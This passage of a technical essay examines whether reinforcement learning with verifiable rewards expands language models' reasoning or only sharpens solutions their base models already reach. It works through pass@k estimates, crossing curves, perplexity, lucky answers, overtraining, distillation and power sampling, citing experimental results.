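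At each of the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of 16 problems, even with 1,024 attempts per problem. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems at these levels within 16 attempts. It had learned to merge several steps into one, for example by writing bae → a directly, and to apply unrelated rules at the same time. Fine-tuning on correct traces improved the model faster than reinforcement learning at first, but the gains then levelled off.

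The reward depended only on the form of the trace and its final letter, so a trace with an illegal step could pass, and fine-tuning would teach the model that step. GRPO also compares the successes with failures on the same problem. Suppose an illegal shortcut appears in two of four successful traces and in all four failed ones. Fine-tuning trains the model on the shortcut twice, whereas GRPO makes it less likely because it is more common among the failures. In the experiment, both methods led the model to try shortcuts. Most of the fine-tuned model's shortcuts were illegal, while a growing share of the GRPO model's were valid.

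Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect when Qwen3-4B had to simplify Boolean circuits within a length limit. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 39 of 40 circuits that fitted the limit, so format problems cannot explain its failures on longer ones. It rarely succeeded at four increasing levels of difficulty beyond the limit, even with 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning with GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits at each level, respectively, within 16 attempts.

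Both models had the same length limit, which also made the problems hard. With a higher limit, the starting model could probably have simplified many of the longer circuits one step at a time. The experiments therefore show that training can make solutions reachable within a fixed length, but not that the starting model would have failed at every length.

But when the network takes a shortcut, it also seems to do more computation in each pass, beyond choosing a different route. To write bae → a, it has to combine two replacements without writing the intermediate result. The Qwen model also learned a kind of shortcut that training neither demonstrated nor required, and applied it correctly in 7 of 9 circuits.

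The pretraining data also mattered. In the letter game, models developed these shortcuts more readily if their pretraining data contained several reductions in a row. A model pretrained on about as many reductions, but with fewer in a row, did much worse. Models could learn shortcuts that were absent from the pretraining data, but only if that data included the procedures the shortcuts shorten.

### Starting from no observed success

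Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, looked for problems that the base model never solves. They turned puzzles from Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game about sorting robots, into programming problems in a custom language. In one family, the program has to accept robots whose tape has a certain sequence of colours. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts at each. These 12,800 failures suggest an average success rate below about 0.02 percent, although the rate could have been higher on a few problems.

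Rewarding only programs that passed every test case (a 0/1 reward) produced no progress, so the researchers first rewarded each program for the share of test cases it passed. This partial credit soon stopped helping, when fewer than 1 percent of programs passed every test, but the 0/1 reward could now reinforce those few. After the switch to the 0/1 reward, accuracy stayed below 1 percent for about 450 more training steps and then jumped to nearly 100 percent.

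This result therefore required a denser reward, although that reward gave the model no worked solutions. Format failures are also unlikely to explain all of the base model's zeros, because some of its programs passed some test cases, and a program with invalid syntax would presumably pass none.

Practice on easier problems could replace the partial credit, but only if the problems were closely related. After basic exercises, training on another kind of pattern matching prepared the model for the target problems, while training on numerical comparisons of similar difficulty did not. On a harder family of problems, the model found no full solutions even with partial credit.

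The same researchers trained a model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. It learned to combine features it had practised separately, such as gravity and a moving container, and solved 60 to 70 percent of some combinations that it had almost never solved before. But it stayed near zero on problems that couldn't be solved by recombining known methods, such as those that required recognising that a ball would follow a perfectly repeating path.

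### Curricula and longer training

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used a teacher to get past the lack of successes. Their method repeats three steps:

1. Sample up to 256 solutions to each training problem to find those that the model rarely or never solves.
2. Fine-tune the model on a teacher's solutions to a few of these problems, between 20 and 43 in each round.
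3. Train with GRPO on a range of problems that includes hard ones but still produces some successes.

After three rounds, pass@256 on AIME and MATH-500 had risen by an average of 9.8 percentage points across the five models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The five base models left a total of 538 problems unsolved after 256 attempts per problem, and the trained models solved 226 of these.

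Some of those 226 solutions may reflect luck, because the count includes only problems that the base model failed, and only the trained model gets another 256 attempts at them. If the base model solves a problem 0.3 percent of the time, it has a 46 percent chance of failing all 256 attempts, and a 54 percent chance of succeeding in a second set of 256 without any training. But luck can also make a trained model fail a problem that the base model solved, and the paper's totals imply that the trained models failed only 38 such problems. The difference between 226 and 38 suggests a real gain.

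The size of the gain is less certain. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the paper reports 86 unsolved problems, but the model's benchmark scores imply 53. Without this model, the total is 173 newly solved problems out of 452. One of the other base models had already learned from DeepSeek-R1, yet it solved only 15 percent of MATH-500 problems on its first attempt. Such models normally solve most of these problems, so a short length limit or a strict answer format may have caused many of the failures. The paper does not state the length limit used in these tests.

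The teacher's contribution is also unclear because Cai and colleagues do not test a model trained on the teacher's solutions without reinforcement learning. The hints may have supplied methods the model lacked, or may only have taught it a writing style that led to more correct answers. Either way, the experiment does not show what a 0/1 reward can achieve without outside help.

Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA introduced ProRL, which uses much longer training, in 2025. According to Sun and colleagues, its clearest gains beyond the base model came on tasks where that model did poorly, especially puzzles with shapes made of letters. Abdulsalam and colleagues cite ProRL as evidence that training can make some problems solvable even when extensive sampling from the base model has failed. Letter-shape puzzles often require an exact layout, so the base model may score zero because it reasoned badly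 or because it put its answer in the wrong format. Telling these causes apart requires reading the failed answers or grading them more flexibly.

NVIDIA's *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2* describes a later version of ProRL that trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 3,000 steps on five kinds of task. Both pass@1 and pass@k kept improving. The method regularly replaces the reference model used in the KL penalty with a more recent one. In the single-problem formula, training with a fixed reference can raise the odds of success by at most a factor of e<sup>1/β</sup>. Each replacement allows another increase of up to that factor, which may be one reason long training moves a model further from its starting point.

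### Chaining attempts, checks and revisions

In Setlur and Kumar's account, a model could reach new solutions by chaining attempts, checks and revisions, without becoming better at any single step. Suppose the model still gets each step of the six-step problem right with probability 0.1, but now checks each step and tries again if it finds a mistake, up to 22 tries in all.

If the checks are always right, the model gets past each step with probability 1 − 0.9<sup>22</sup>, or 0.90. It solves the whole problem 54 percent of the time, about as often as if training had raised the probability of each step to 0.9. The trace contains fewer than 60 attempted steps on average. Without checks, the model would have to sample about a million complete solutions separately to find one that works.

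Imperfect checking reduces the gain, but the gain can still be large. Suppose the model accepts every correct step and 5 percent of incorrect ones, with unlimited retries. About 69 percent of the steps it accepts will be correct, so it solves the problem 11 percent of the time. If it accepts correct and incorrect steps equally often, checking does not help, and the success rate remains one in a million.

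Setlur and Kumar argue that a model which learns to chain steps in this way should improve further when given more tokens than it had in training. They expect mostly sharpening when the training problems are narrow, the reward is 0/1 and the length limit is short (below about 8,192 tokens). A short limit leaves little room for retries, so the model can raise its reward by repeating the kinds of solution that already work, and its outputs become shorter and less varied. Setlur and Kumar compare this to finding a better prompt, and suggest that careful prompting of the base model might often produce the same gains. They also point out that researchers have raised MATH-500 scores by rewarding format or agreement with a majority vote, which suggests that some gains there do not require learning from correct answers.

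Their earlier experiments fit this account. After training on 12,000 mathematics problems with a 0/1 reward, the model rarely solved hard problems that the starting model had failed in 256 attempts. It solved many more after training with a denser reward, which gave credit for progress during the solution. Here, as in Manufactoria, much of the new ability to solve such problems came from the extra reward signal.

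Training can go beyond sharpening even with short token limits, narrow data and a 0/1 reward. Yuan and colleagues used a 0/1 reward, one kind of problem and a limit of 8,192 tokens, and the trained model still gained most on hard problems when given many attempts. In the letter game, a limit of 256 tokens encouraged the model to find shortcuts. In both cases, the model's usual method earned too little reward, and a better method turned up often enough for training to reinforce it. If the usual method already earns most of the reward, training puts much less pressure on the model to find another.

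Because of chaining, a fair comparison has to give the base model the same token budget as the trained model and prompt it to check each step and retry. If the base model then solved the same problems, training would mainly have taught the model to check and retry without being prompted. If the base model stopped early or lost track of its work, training would have added the ability to sustain a long procedure.

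### What the proofs of autumn 2026 imply

In autumn 2026, AI systems solved several major open problems in mathematics. In October, for example, OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. Mathematicians had no proof of it, so the models could not have copied one from their training data. This shows that language models can do more than repeat known solutions. But it doesn't settle Yue and colleagues' claim, which is about whether a trained model can solve problems that its own base model cannot, because the base model could also combine known ideas in new ways.

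The difference between the two models would be larger on long proofs, because errors compound with each step. If a proof needs 100 hard steps and the base model gets each one right half the time, it completes the proof less than once in 10<sup>30</sup> attempts. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes it in 37 percent of attempts. A correctness reward could produce such an improvement, but so could better pretraining or a larger model. Search could also make up for unreliable steps. If a program checked each step and let the model retry, the 50 percent model would finish the proof in about 200 attempted steps on average.

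A developer therefore cannot tell from the proofs alone how much the correctness reward contributed. To find out, they would have to give the base model the same problems, with the same prompts, token budget, tools and search, and compare its success rate with the trained model's.

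## What many attempts per problem reveal about the base model

When a trained model solves a problem that its base model misses, we can let the base model try again hundreds or thousands of times. If every attempt fails, training may have made the solution reachable, but a single success shows that it already was. Pass@k at large k makes this comparison over a whole set of problems, and the results are the main evidence for the view that RLVR only selects among solutions the base model can already reach. Because these results measure what the base model can solve in many attempts, they provide little evidence about greedy decoding.

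### Estimating pass@k

Drawing k outputs per problem and checking whether any of them passes gives a very noisy estimate. Yue and colleagues therefore use an estimator from research on code generation. For each problem they draw n outputs, where n is at least k, count the c outputs that pass, and calculate

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k outputs that contain no passing one. If one of 256 outputs passes, the estimate for k = 128 is 0.5, because half of the possible groups of 128 include that output. The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals the true value. Simply putting c/n into the formula 1 − (1 − s)<sup>k</sup> gives a result that is too low on average.

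The estimate gets noisier as k approaches n. When the two are equal, each problem scores 0 or 1, so a single correct output, even a lucky one, earns the full score. Yue and colleagues set n to the largest k on each curve, so the curves are noisiest at the right-hand end, where they usually cross. A score of zero also doesn't prove that the model can't solve a problem. After n failures, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its success rate is still about 3/n, which is 1.2 percent for 256 attempts and 0.02 percent for 16,384.

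The base and trained models' curves can cross if training raises the success rate on some problems but lowers it to zero on others. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems 5 percent of the time, and after training it solves seven of them 90 percent of the time and never solves the other three. The trained model leads by 63 percent to 5 percent on one attempt, but it can't get past 70 percent, and the base model overtakes it at 24 attempts. With many attempts, a problem that a model solves 5 percent of the time counts almost as much as one it solves 90 percent of the time, so the score depends mainly on how many problems have a success rate close to zero.

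### Where the curves cross

Yue and colleagues compared base and trained models in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 8B, and versions of these that other researchers had trained with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH, rewarding only correctness. The six test sets ranged from GSM8K to AIME 2024. Each model made 128 attempts at most problems and 1,024 at those from the two small competition sets, AMC 2023 and AIME 2024. The base and trained models received the same prompt, without worked examples, and could write up to 16,384 tokens.

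The trained models scored higher with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts and then moved ahead. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate math and science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Two stronger trained models, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, initially led by up to almost 30 points on AIME 2024, but their base models also overtook them. The pattern was similar for a model trained on about 12,000 programming problems and for one trained on geometry problems with diagrams.

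Yue and colleagues also trained their own models. The table shows a 7-billion-parameter model's results during one GRPO run, on its training problems and on held-out problems, both from Omni-MATH.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Held-out problems, pass@1 | Held-out problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
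| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while pass@256 fell by 2 points. On the held-out problems, pass@1 rose by only 3 points over the same steps, and pass@256 fell by more than 4.

The curves don't always cross. Yue and colleagues trained the same base model with six algorithms, and on MATH-500 all six versions were still slightly ahead at k = 256, scoring 96.4 to 97.4 percent against the base model's 96.2. On the held-out Omni-MATH problems, three of the six were ahead by 0.1 to 0.6 points. Differences this small could easily be noise. The choice of algorithm also made little difference to how well the models selected correct solutions. On the held-out problems, every version's pass@1 was still 41 to 45 points below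 the base model's pass@256, so even if RLVR only selects among solutions the base model can already produce, there is still a lot of room to improve.

The lists of solved problems closely fit the idea of selection. On AIME 2024, one 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of 30 problems. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. On a block of about 50 problems from the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, the trained model solved 20, and the base model solved all but one of those.

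Some of the narrowing may come from the usual decoding settings, a temperature of 0.6 and top-p of 0.95. Suppose a model gives one token probability 0.8 and the alternative 0.2. At temperature 0.6, the alternative's probability falls to 0.09, and top-p sampling keeps it. If training lowers the alternative from 0.2 to 0.1, the temperature reduces it to 0.025 and top-p sampling removes it, so the trained model will never write that token, however many samples it gets. Yue and colleagues tested a related explanation by raising the trained model's temperature until its tokens were about as varied as the base model's. This helped slightly, but the base model still did better.

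### What perplexity leaves out

Two models can solve the same problem in different ways, so Yue and colleagues also measured how predictable the base model finds the trained model's traces. They used perplexity, which for a trace of T tokens is

exp(−(1/T) Σ<sub>t</sub> log P(token t | problem and earlier tokens))

A response's perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of its token probabilities. If every token has probability one half, the perplexity is 2. Yue and colleagues chose two AIME problems at random and sampled 16 responses per problem from each of the base and trained models. When computed with the base model's probabilities, the perplexity of the trained model's responses was about the same as that of the more predictable of the base model's own responses. Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained model's reasoning paths already exist in the base model's output distribution.

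Two problems are a small basis for a claim about reasoning paths in general, but averaging over tokens is the more serious weakness. Suppose the base model gives probability 0.9 to each of the 1,000 tokens in a trace. The perplexity is 1.11. If 40 of those tokens have probability 0.1 instead, the perplexity rises only to 1.21, but the trace becomes about 10<sup>38</sup> times less likely. The perplexity is the same whether those 40 tokens are just choices of wording or hard steps that every solution needs. If they are choices of wording, their low probability hardly matters, because the base model can make the same argument in other words. If they are hard steps, the base model will practically never finish a solution.

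Wu and colleagues measured the perplexity of DeepSeek-R1's solutions to OlympiadBench problems that only their trained model had solved, and found 1.41 under the base model and 1.28 under the trained one. For a solution of 1,000 tokens, even this small difference makes the exact text about 10<sup>42</sup> times more likely under the trained model than under the base model.

Low perplexity shows that most of the trained model's text is predictable to the base model. We would expect this whether training only selects among solutions the base model can already produce or changes a few important choices.

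### Lucky answers

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that guesses uniformly at random would therefore get 23 percent of AIME problems right at least once in 256 attempts, and 64 percent in 1,024 attempts. A language model can do better by ruling out implausible answers.

Guessing helps both models, but it helps more when answers vary, because a model that always gives the same wrong answer gains nothing from extra attempts. Wu and colleagues found that training made final answers less varied in every comparison they ran. For DAPO-32B, the entropy of the answers, which measures how spread out they are, fell from 1.61 to 0.61, even though the model became less certain about individual tokens on average. Some of the base models' advantage on AIME at large k may therefore come from a wider variety of guesses.

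Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and checked traces by hand. They took the hardest problems each model had solved, with a success rate below 5 percent, and looked for at least one sound trace among those that reached the right answer. For AIME, they first removed 12 problems that the base model could occasionally answer without reasoning, and they also left out one ambiguous case for the base model.

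| Test set | Base model: problems with a sound trace | Trained model: problems with a sound trace |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 24 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| AIME 2024 | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Visual mathematics | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

The GSM8K result is good evidence that the base model reaches rare solutions by reasoning, but GSM8K is the easiest set, and six AIME problems is a very small sample.

Traces like these are also hard to judge. One of the two AIME traces that Yue and colleagues print as examples of correct reasoning contains two arithmetic errors that happen to cancel. The problem gives the number of a town's 900 residents who own each of four things, and the model has to add 195, 367, 562 and 900. It gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905. This brings it back to the correct value of 1,119, and it ends with the right final equation and the correct answer, 73.

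### Requiring a sound trace

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* proposes a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K. It uses the same estimator as Pass@K but counts an output only if both its final answer and its trace are correct. The experiments produced too many traces for people to read, so an 8-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1 judged each one three times.

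The paper compares Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-32B. Under ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained model and sometimes overtook it, as in the earlier experiments. Under the stricter measure, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, up to 1,024 attempts. The gap was especially large on AIME 2025, whose problems the base model could not have memorised because they appeared after its training data cutoff. The difference was small on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, because the base model solves most of those problems correctly within a few attempts. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, perhaps because it includes many physics problems and DAPO-32B trained only on mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

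The paper's examples show how a wrong trace can reach the right answer. In an AIME 2024 problem about a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola, the base model assumed that the rhombus was a square and still got the correct answer, 480. In another problem, it had to count, in five cases, the octagon colourings that meet a certain condition. It counted 1, 8, 20, 40 and 46. The correct counts are 1, 8, 28, 56 and 22, but both lists add up to 115. Over a thousand attempts, some errors will cancel by chance, and a model may also remember the answers to older problems.

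The judge is the weak point of this experiment. Its instructions list missing steps as a type of error, and the base model writes much less than the trained one. On a similar group of mathematics benchmarks, Wu and colleagues measured averages of 1,426 tokens for the base model and 4,989 for DAPO-32B. A judge that learned from long, careful traces may reject short solutions that a mathematician would accept. Judging each trace three times doesn't remove this kind of bias, because the same model will tend to repeat its mistake.

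The paper reports results under three rules, which accept a trace if any, most or all of its three judgements are favourable. The strictest rule catches more unsound traces but also rejects more sound ones. If the judge wrongly rejects a sound trace 20 percent of the time, and its mistakes are independent, requiring three approvals rejects 49 percent of sound traces. This hardly affects a model with hundreds of sound traces for a problem, but a model with only one could lose credit for solving it. The researchers checked some of the most difficult cases by hand and considered the judge reliable, though not infallible. They tested only one pair of models. Lucky answers therefore probably inflate the base model's score on AIME, but the result doesn't establish by how much.

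### Programming as a check on guessing

Yue and colleagues found that the curves also cross on programming problems. A program that passes a good set of unit tests is very unlikely to be a guess, so lucky answers are unlikely to be the whole explanation for the crossing.

There is some evidence that trained models stay ahead of their base model even with many attempts. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* cites a result from the developers of AceReason-Nemotron, a series of trained models. They tested up to 1,024 attempts on version 6 of LiveCodeBench and reported a persistent lead, which they took as a sign that base models guess on other benchmarks. But when Wu and colleagues gave the 7-billion-parameter model in that series 2,048 attempts at each problem, the lead disappeared, with the base model solving 84 of the 131 problems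 and the trained model solving 83.

Unit tests can miss bugs, and with thousands of attempts, even rare false passes add up. Still, the programming results suggest that base models are capable of many correct solutions that they seldom write.

### Problems gained and problems lost

An average doesn't show which problems each model solves, so Wu and colleagues sorted problems by whether the base model, the trained model, both or neither had solved them at least once. Most of the base models in their study had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces.

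| Trained model | Both solve | Only the trained model solves | Only the base model solves | Neither solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

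The first five models got 4,096 or 8,192 attempts at each mathematics problem and at least 1,024 at the others. OLMo got only 256, so its counts are noisier. Every trained model gained some problems but lost more. A model can also gain and lose problems without changing its total. On one language task, AceReason-Nemotron 7B and its base model each solved 12 problems, but only 10 were the same.

Wu and colleagues also examined whether ProRL's gains on puzzles came from better reasoning or from learning the required answer format. They made the format instructions clearer and accepted answers in other layouts, such as fractions in a different notation or digits without spaces between them. Under these rules, ProRL solved 96 percent of the problems in a hard graph-colouring task on the first attempt and the base model solved 12 percent, but both solved all of them with 2,048 attempts. On three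 other tasks, including a one-dimensional pattern puzzle, ProRL kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts tested, so format alone probably doesn't explain those gains. On a task that involves counting animals' legs, ProRL led by 28 percent to 4 with one attempt, but the base model led by 40 percent to 30 with 1,024.

### Training for too long

The balance of gains and losses also depends on when training stops. Suqin Yuan, Jinkun Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that RLVR enables a model to solve new problems, but that continued training on problems it can already solve hides this gain.

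Their argument starts from the pass@k formula. If a model's success rate s on a problem rises by a small amount, pass@k on that problem rises by k(1 − s)<sup>k−1</sup> times that amount. For k = 256, this factor is 256 when s is 0 and about 4 × 10<sup>−13</sup> when s is 1/8. Once one in eight attempts succeeds, more training on that problem can still raise pass@1, but it adds almost nothing to pass@256. The training also continues to concentrate probability on the solutions the model already produces most often. Because the model uses the same weights for every problem, this can make rare solutions to other problems rarer.

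Suqin Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through about 7,500 problems from MATH. They tested it with 256 attempts at each of 976 problems from AIME 2025, Minerva and OlympiadBench. The base model had solved 711 of these and failed every attempt at the other 265. After two passes, the trained model solved 70 of the 265. After 20 passes, it solved only 38 of the 265 and no longer solved 152 of the 711. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, average pass@1 on Minerva and OlympiadBench rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent.

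Many of these changes could be luck, and Suqin Yuan and colleagues provide a way to check. If a model hasn't changed and one of its 512 outputs for a problem is correct, that output is equally likely to fall in the first batch of 256 or the second, so a single success is very weak evidence of a change. If five were correct, all five would fall in the second batch only 3 percent of the time. After 20 passes, only 3 of the 38 gains had five or more correct outputs, compared with 32 of the 152 losses.

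An unchanged model has at most about a 1 percent chance of going from no successes on a problem to five or more, whatever its success rate. Luck could therefore explain three such gains among 976 problems, but not 32 losses. This run gives much stronger evidence of lost solutions than of lasting new ones.

Wu and colleagues saw a similar decline in a different model. After 30 training steps, it had gained 13 OlympiadBench problems and lost 22. By step 300, the gains had shrunk to 5 and the losses had grown to 61.

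In another experiment, Suqin Yuan and colleagues updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. Under GRPO, these groups contribute no gradient. The researchers instead gave every failed output a reward of −1 without comparing it to the rest of its group, so each update made the wrong outputs less likely. Pass@256 rose above the base model's score on the harder benchmarks, although no update reinforced a correct output. Suppressing common mistakes most likely left more probability for solutions the base model could already write. The model could probably already solve many of these problems some of the time, because a model that solves a problem 5 percent of the time still fails all eight attempts 66 percent of the time.

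Suqin Yuan and colleagues then designed a training method that gives the most weight to problems the model rarely or never solves. The trained model's pass@256 matched or exceeded the base model's on all four test sets, and its pass@1 rose, for example from 64.5 to 75.6 percent on MATH-500. The largest improvement in pass@256, from 53.3 to 63.3 percent on AIME 2025, amounts to only three problems. But the results show that a correctness reward can raise pass@1 without reducing how many problems the model can solve in 256 attempts.

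Zhou (2026) argues in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* that the problems most at risk are "boundary" problems, which the base model solves between about 0.2 and 10 percent of the time. If the success rate is 1 percent, 92 percent of groups of eight attempts contain no success, so the reward rarely reinforces the correct traces. Meanwhile, updates on other problems keep changing the shared weights, and the correct traces may disappear before training samples one. Problems that the model usually solves are safer because training keeps reinforcing their solutions, and problems it almost never solves have few correct traces to begin with.

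Zhou reports that GRPO lost an average of 654 boundary problems in a test on 3,000 problems, but also reports an average of only 201 lost problems of all kinds. These figures can't both be right if they describe the same test, so the explanation for the losses is more useful than the counts.

### Learning from a stronger model's traces

Yue and colleagues also tested distillation, which is fine-tuning on traces from a stronger model. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's traces scored well above the base model at every k they tested. They conclude that distillation can teach reasoning patterns the base model lacks, which RLVR did not do in their experiments. However, the distilled model learned from long traces, so some of its advantage may come from writing longer responses.

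Wu and colleagues trained two copies of that base model on the same problems, one by fine-tuning on solutions and one by reinforcement learning. With 256 attempts per problem, the fine-tuned copy solved at least as many problems as the base model on all six test sets, while the reinforcement learning copy solved fewer than the base model on four. On Minerva, the reinforcement learning copy solved 41 percent of problems with one attempt, compared with 36 percent for the fine-tuned copy. With 256 attempts, the fine-tuned copy solved 67 percent and the reinforcement learning copy 55 percent.

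Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2025), in *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, measured how varied the traces were. They drew 256 traces per problem from models of three sizes and grouped those with similar wording. Reinforcement learning greatly reduced the number of distinct wrong traces. It also reduced the number of distinct correct ones, even though it improved accuracy. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's traces added distinct correct traces but did not remove the wrong ones. Traces with different wording can use the same method, so these counts only roughly indicate how many ways a model can solve a problem. They fit the idea that reinforcement learning concentrates a model on a few successful solutions, while fine-tuning on a stronger model's traces adds others.

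### What a crossing of the curves establishes

Where the base model's curve is above the trained model's, the base model has solved more of the test problems within that number of attempts. This contradicts the simplest version of the claim that RLVR adds ability, in which the trained model can solve everything the base model can and more. Training could still have let the model solve some new problems, because a model can gain those while losing a larger number of others.

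Where the curves cross also depends on the problems in the test. If a base model solves 96 percent of MATH-500 within 256 attempts, training can raise that figure by at most four percentage points. On a problem like the earlier six-step one, which the base model solves once in a million attempts, a trained model that had become reliable at each step would still be ahead after 1,024 attempts. A benchmark therefore favours the selection view if the base model can sometimes solve most of its problems, and the opposing view if the problems require many hard steps.

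Pass@k also doesn't measure how a model got its answer. In the example of the sum from 1 to 100, a base model that adds the numbers one by one and a trained model that pairs them would both get full marks. They would also both get full marks if the trained network had learned to combine two steps in a single pass, as the models in the letter-shrinking game seemed to do. Both models could solve a problem with different computation at each token, and taking more samples would not reveal the difference.

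The base model's score at k = 1,024 relies on a verifier to pick out the correct output. Without one, a user with 1,024 candidate answers doesn't yet have a solution. The trained model gives a correct answer on its first attempt more often than the base model does, with no verifier. To match that, the base model would need a way to find its better traces without being told which ones are right.

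## How much better decoding alone gets from the base model

A base model assigns a probability to every trace it writes, and several methods use these probabilities to try to pick out the good traces without training, a verifier, or an answer key. If such a method matched a trained model with a reasonable amount of compute, the base model could already have reached the trained model's solutions, and greedy decoding would have been a poor way to find them.

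### Branching at the first token

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, Wang and Zhou (2024) gave pretrained models questions with no worked examples and no request to show steps. With greedy decoding, the models usually answered immediately. One question was how much 16 glasses cost if one glass costs $5 and every second glass costs 60 percent of that. Google's PaLM 2 Large answered "$60.00". Wang and Zhou then started the response with each of the model's ten most probable first tokens in turn and decoded greedily from there. The tenth most probable token, "We", led to a worked solution and the right answer, $64.

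A majority vote would have missed it, because $60 was the most common answer. Wang and Zhou instead measured the model's confidence in the final answer, as the gap between the two highest token probabilities, averaged over the answer's tokens. The worked solution scored 0.994, while the $60 answers shown in the paper scored below 0.06.

On the first 100 GSM8K questions, this rule raised PaLM 2's accuracy from 44 percent with greedy decoding to 72 percent. Picking the path with the highest total probability gave only 37 percent. Picking the path with the highest average log-probability per token gave 51 percent, so total probability probably did badly partly because short texts tend to have high probabilities.

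On GSM8K as a whole, branching raised accuracy from 34.8 to 63.2 percent, close to the 67.8 percent of a version of PaLM 2 that Google had trained to follow instructions. The additional correct solutions were reachable within ten attempts, but greedy decoding missed them because, as in the parity experiments, it began with an answer instead of working through the problem. Branching helped less on complex artificial tasks, where step-by-step paths were rarer and the models needed worked examples to imitate.

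Newer base models often write out their reasoning without being asked to. For example, Qwen2.5-Math-7B writes about 600 tokens per MATH-500 problem. Choosing between full solutions from such a model is harder than getting it to write one.

### Power sampling

Karan and Du do this with the probability of the whole trace. If the base model writes trace y with probability p(y), their method, power sampling, aims to write it with probability

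p(y)<sup>α</sup> / Σ<sub>y′</sub> p(y′)<sup>α</sup>

Setting α = 1 gives ordinary sampling, and raising α concentrates probability on the most likely trace. They use α = 4, so if one trace was twice as likely as another, it becomes 16 times as likely.

Lowering the temperature to 1/4 also raises probabilities to the fourth power, but it does so one token at a time. Suppose a model's first token is A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. A leads to six equally likely completions, so each full trace has probability 0.1. B leads to only one, so that trace has probability 0.4.

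| Decoding rule | Starts with A | Starts with B |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 100% | 0% |
| Temperature 1/4 | 84% | 16% |
| Power sampling, α = 4 | 2% | 98% |

Low-temperature sampling favors A because 0.6<sup>4</sup> = 0.1296 is larger than 0.4<sup>4</sup> = 0.0256. Power sampling raises the probability of each full trace to the fourth power before adding, which gives 6 × 0.1<sup>4</sup> = 0.0006 for A and 0.4<sup>4</sup> = 0.0256 for B. It favors B because B's probability is all in one trace, while A's is split across six.

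Computing the denominator would mean adding up every possible text. The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which dates from 1953, avoids this because it only needs to compare two traces at a time:

1. Write a block of 192 tokens at temperature 1/4.
2. Pick a random position anywhere in the text so far, and rewrite everything from there to the end of the block.
3. Calculate the ratio of the new text's p<sup>α</sup> to the old text's, and correct it for how readily the rewriting step produces each of them.
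4. If the result is at least 1, keep the new text. Otherwise keep it with a probability equal to the result.
5. After ten rewrites, move on to the next block.

In the example, the ratio for replacing one of A's traces with B's is 4<sup>4</sup> = 256. The correction lowers it to 216, so the algorithm always accepts the change. It accepts the reverse change with probability 1/216. After enough rewrites, the samples follow the power distribution regardless of the starting text. Karan and Du estimate that, with their settings, the algorithm generates 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

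The method was compared with models trained with GRPO on MATH problems. That training did not target HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems.

| Model and benchmark | Base, temperature 1 | Base, temperature 1/4 | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH-500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
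| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

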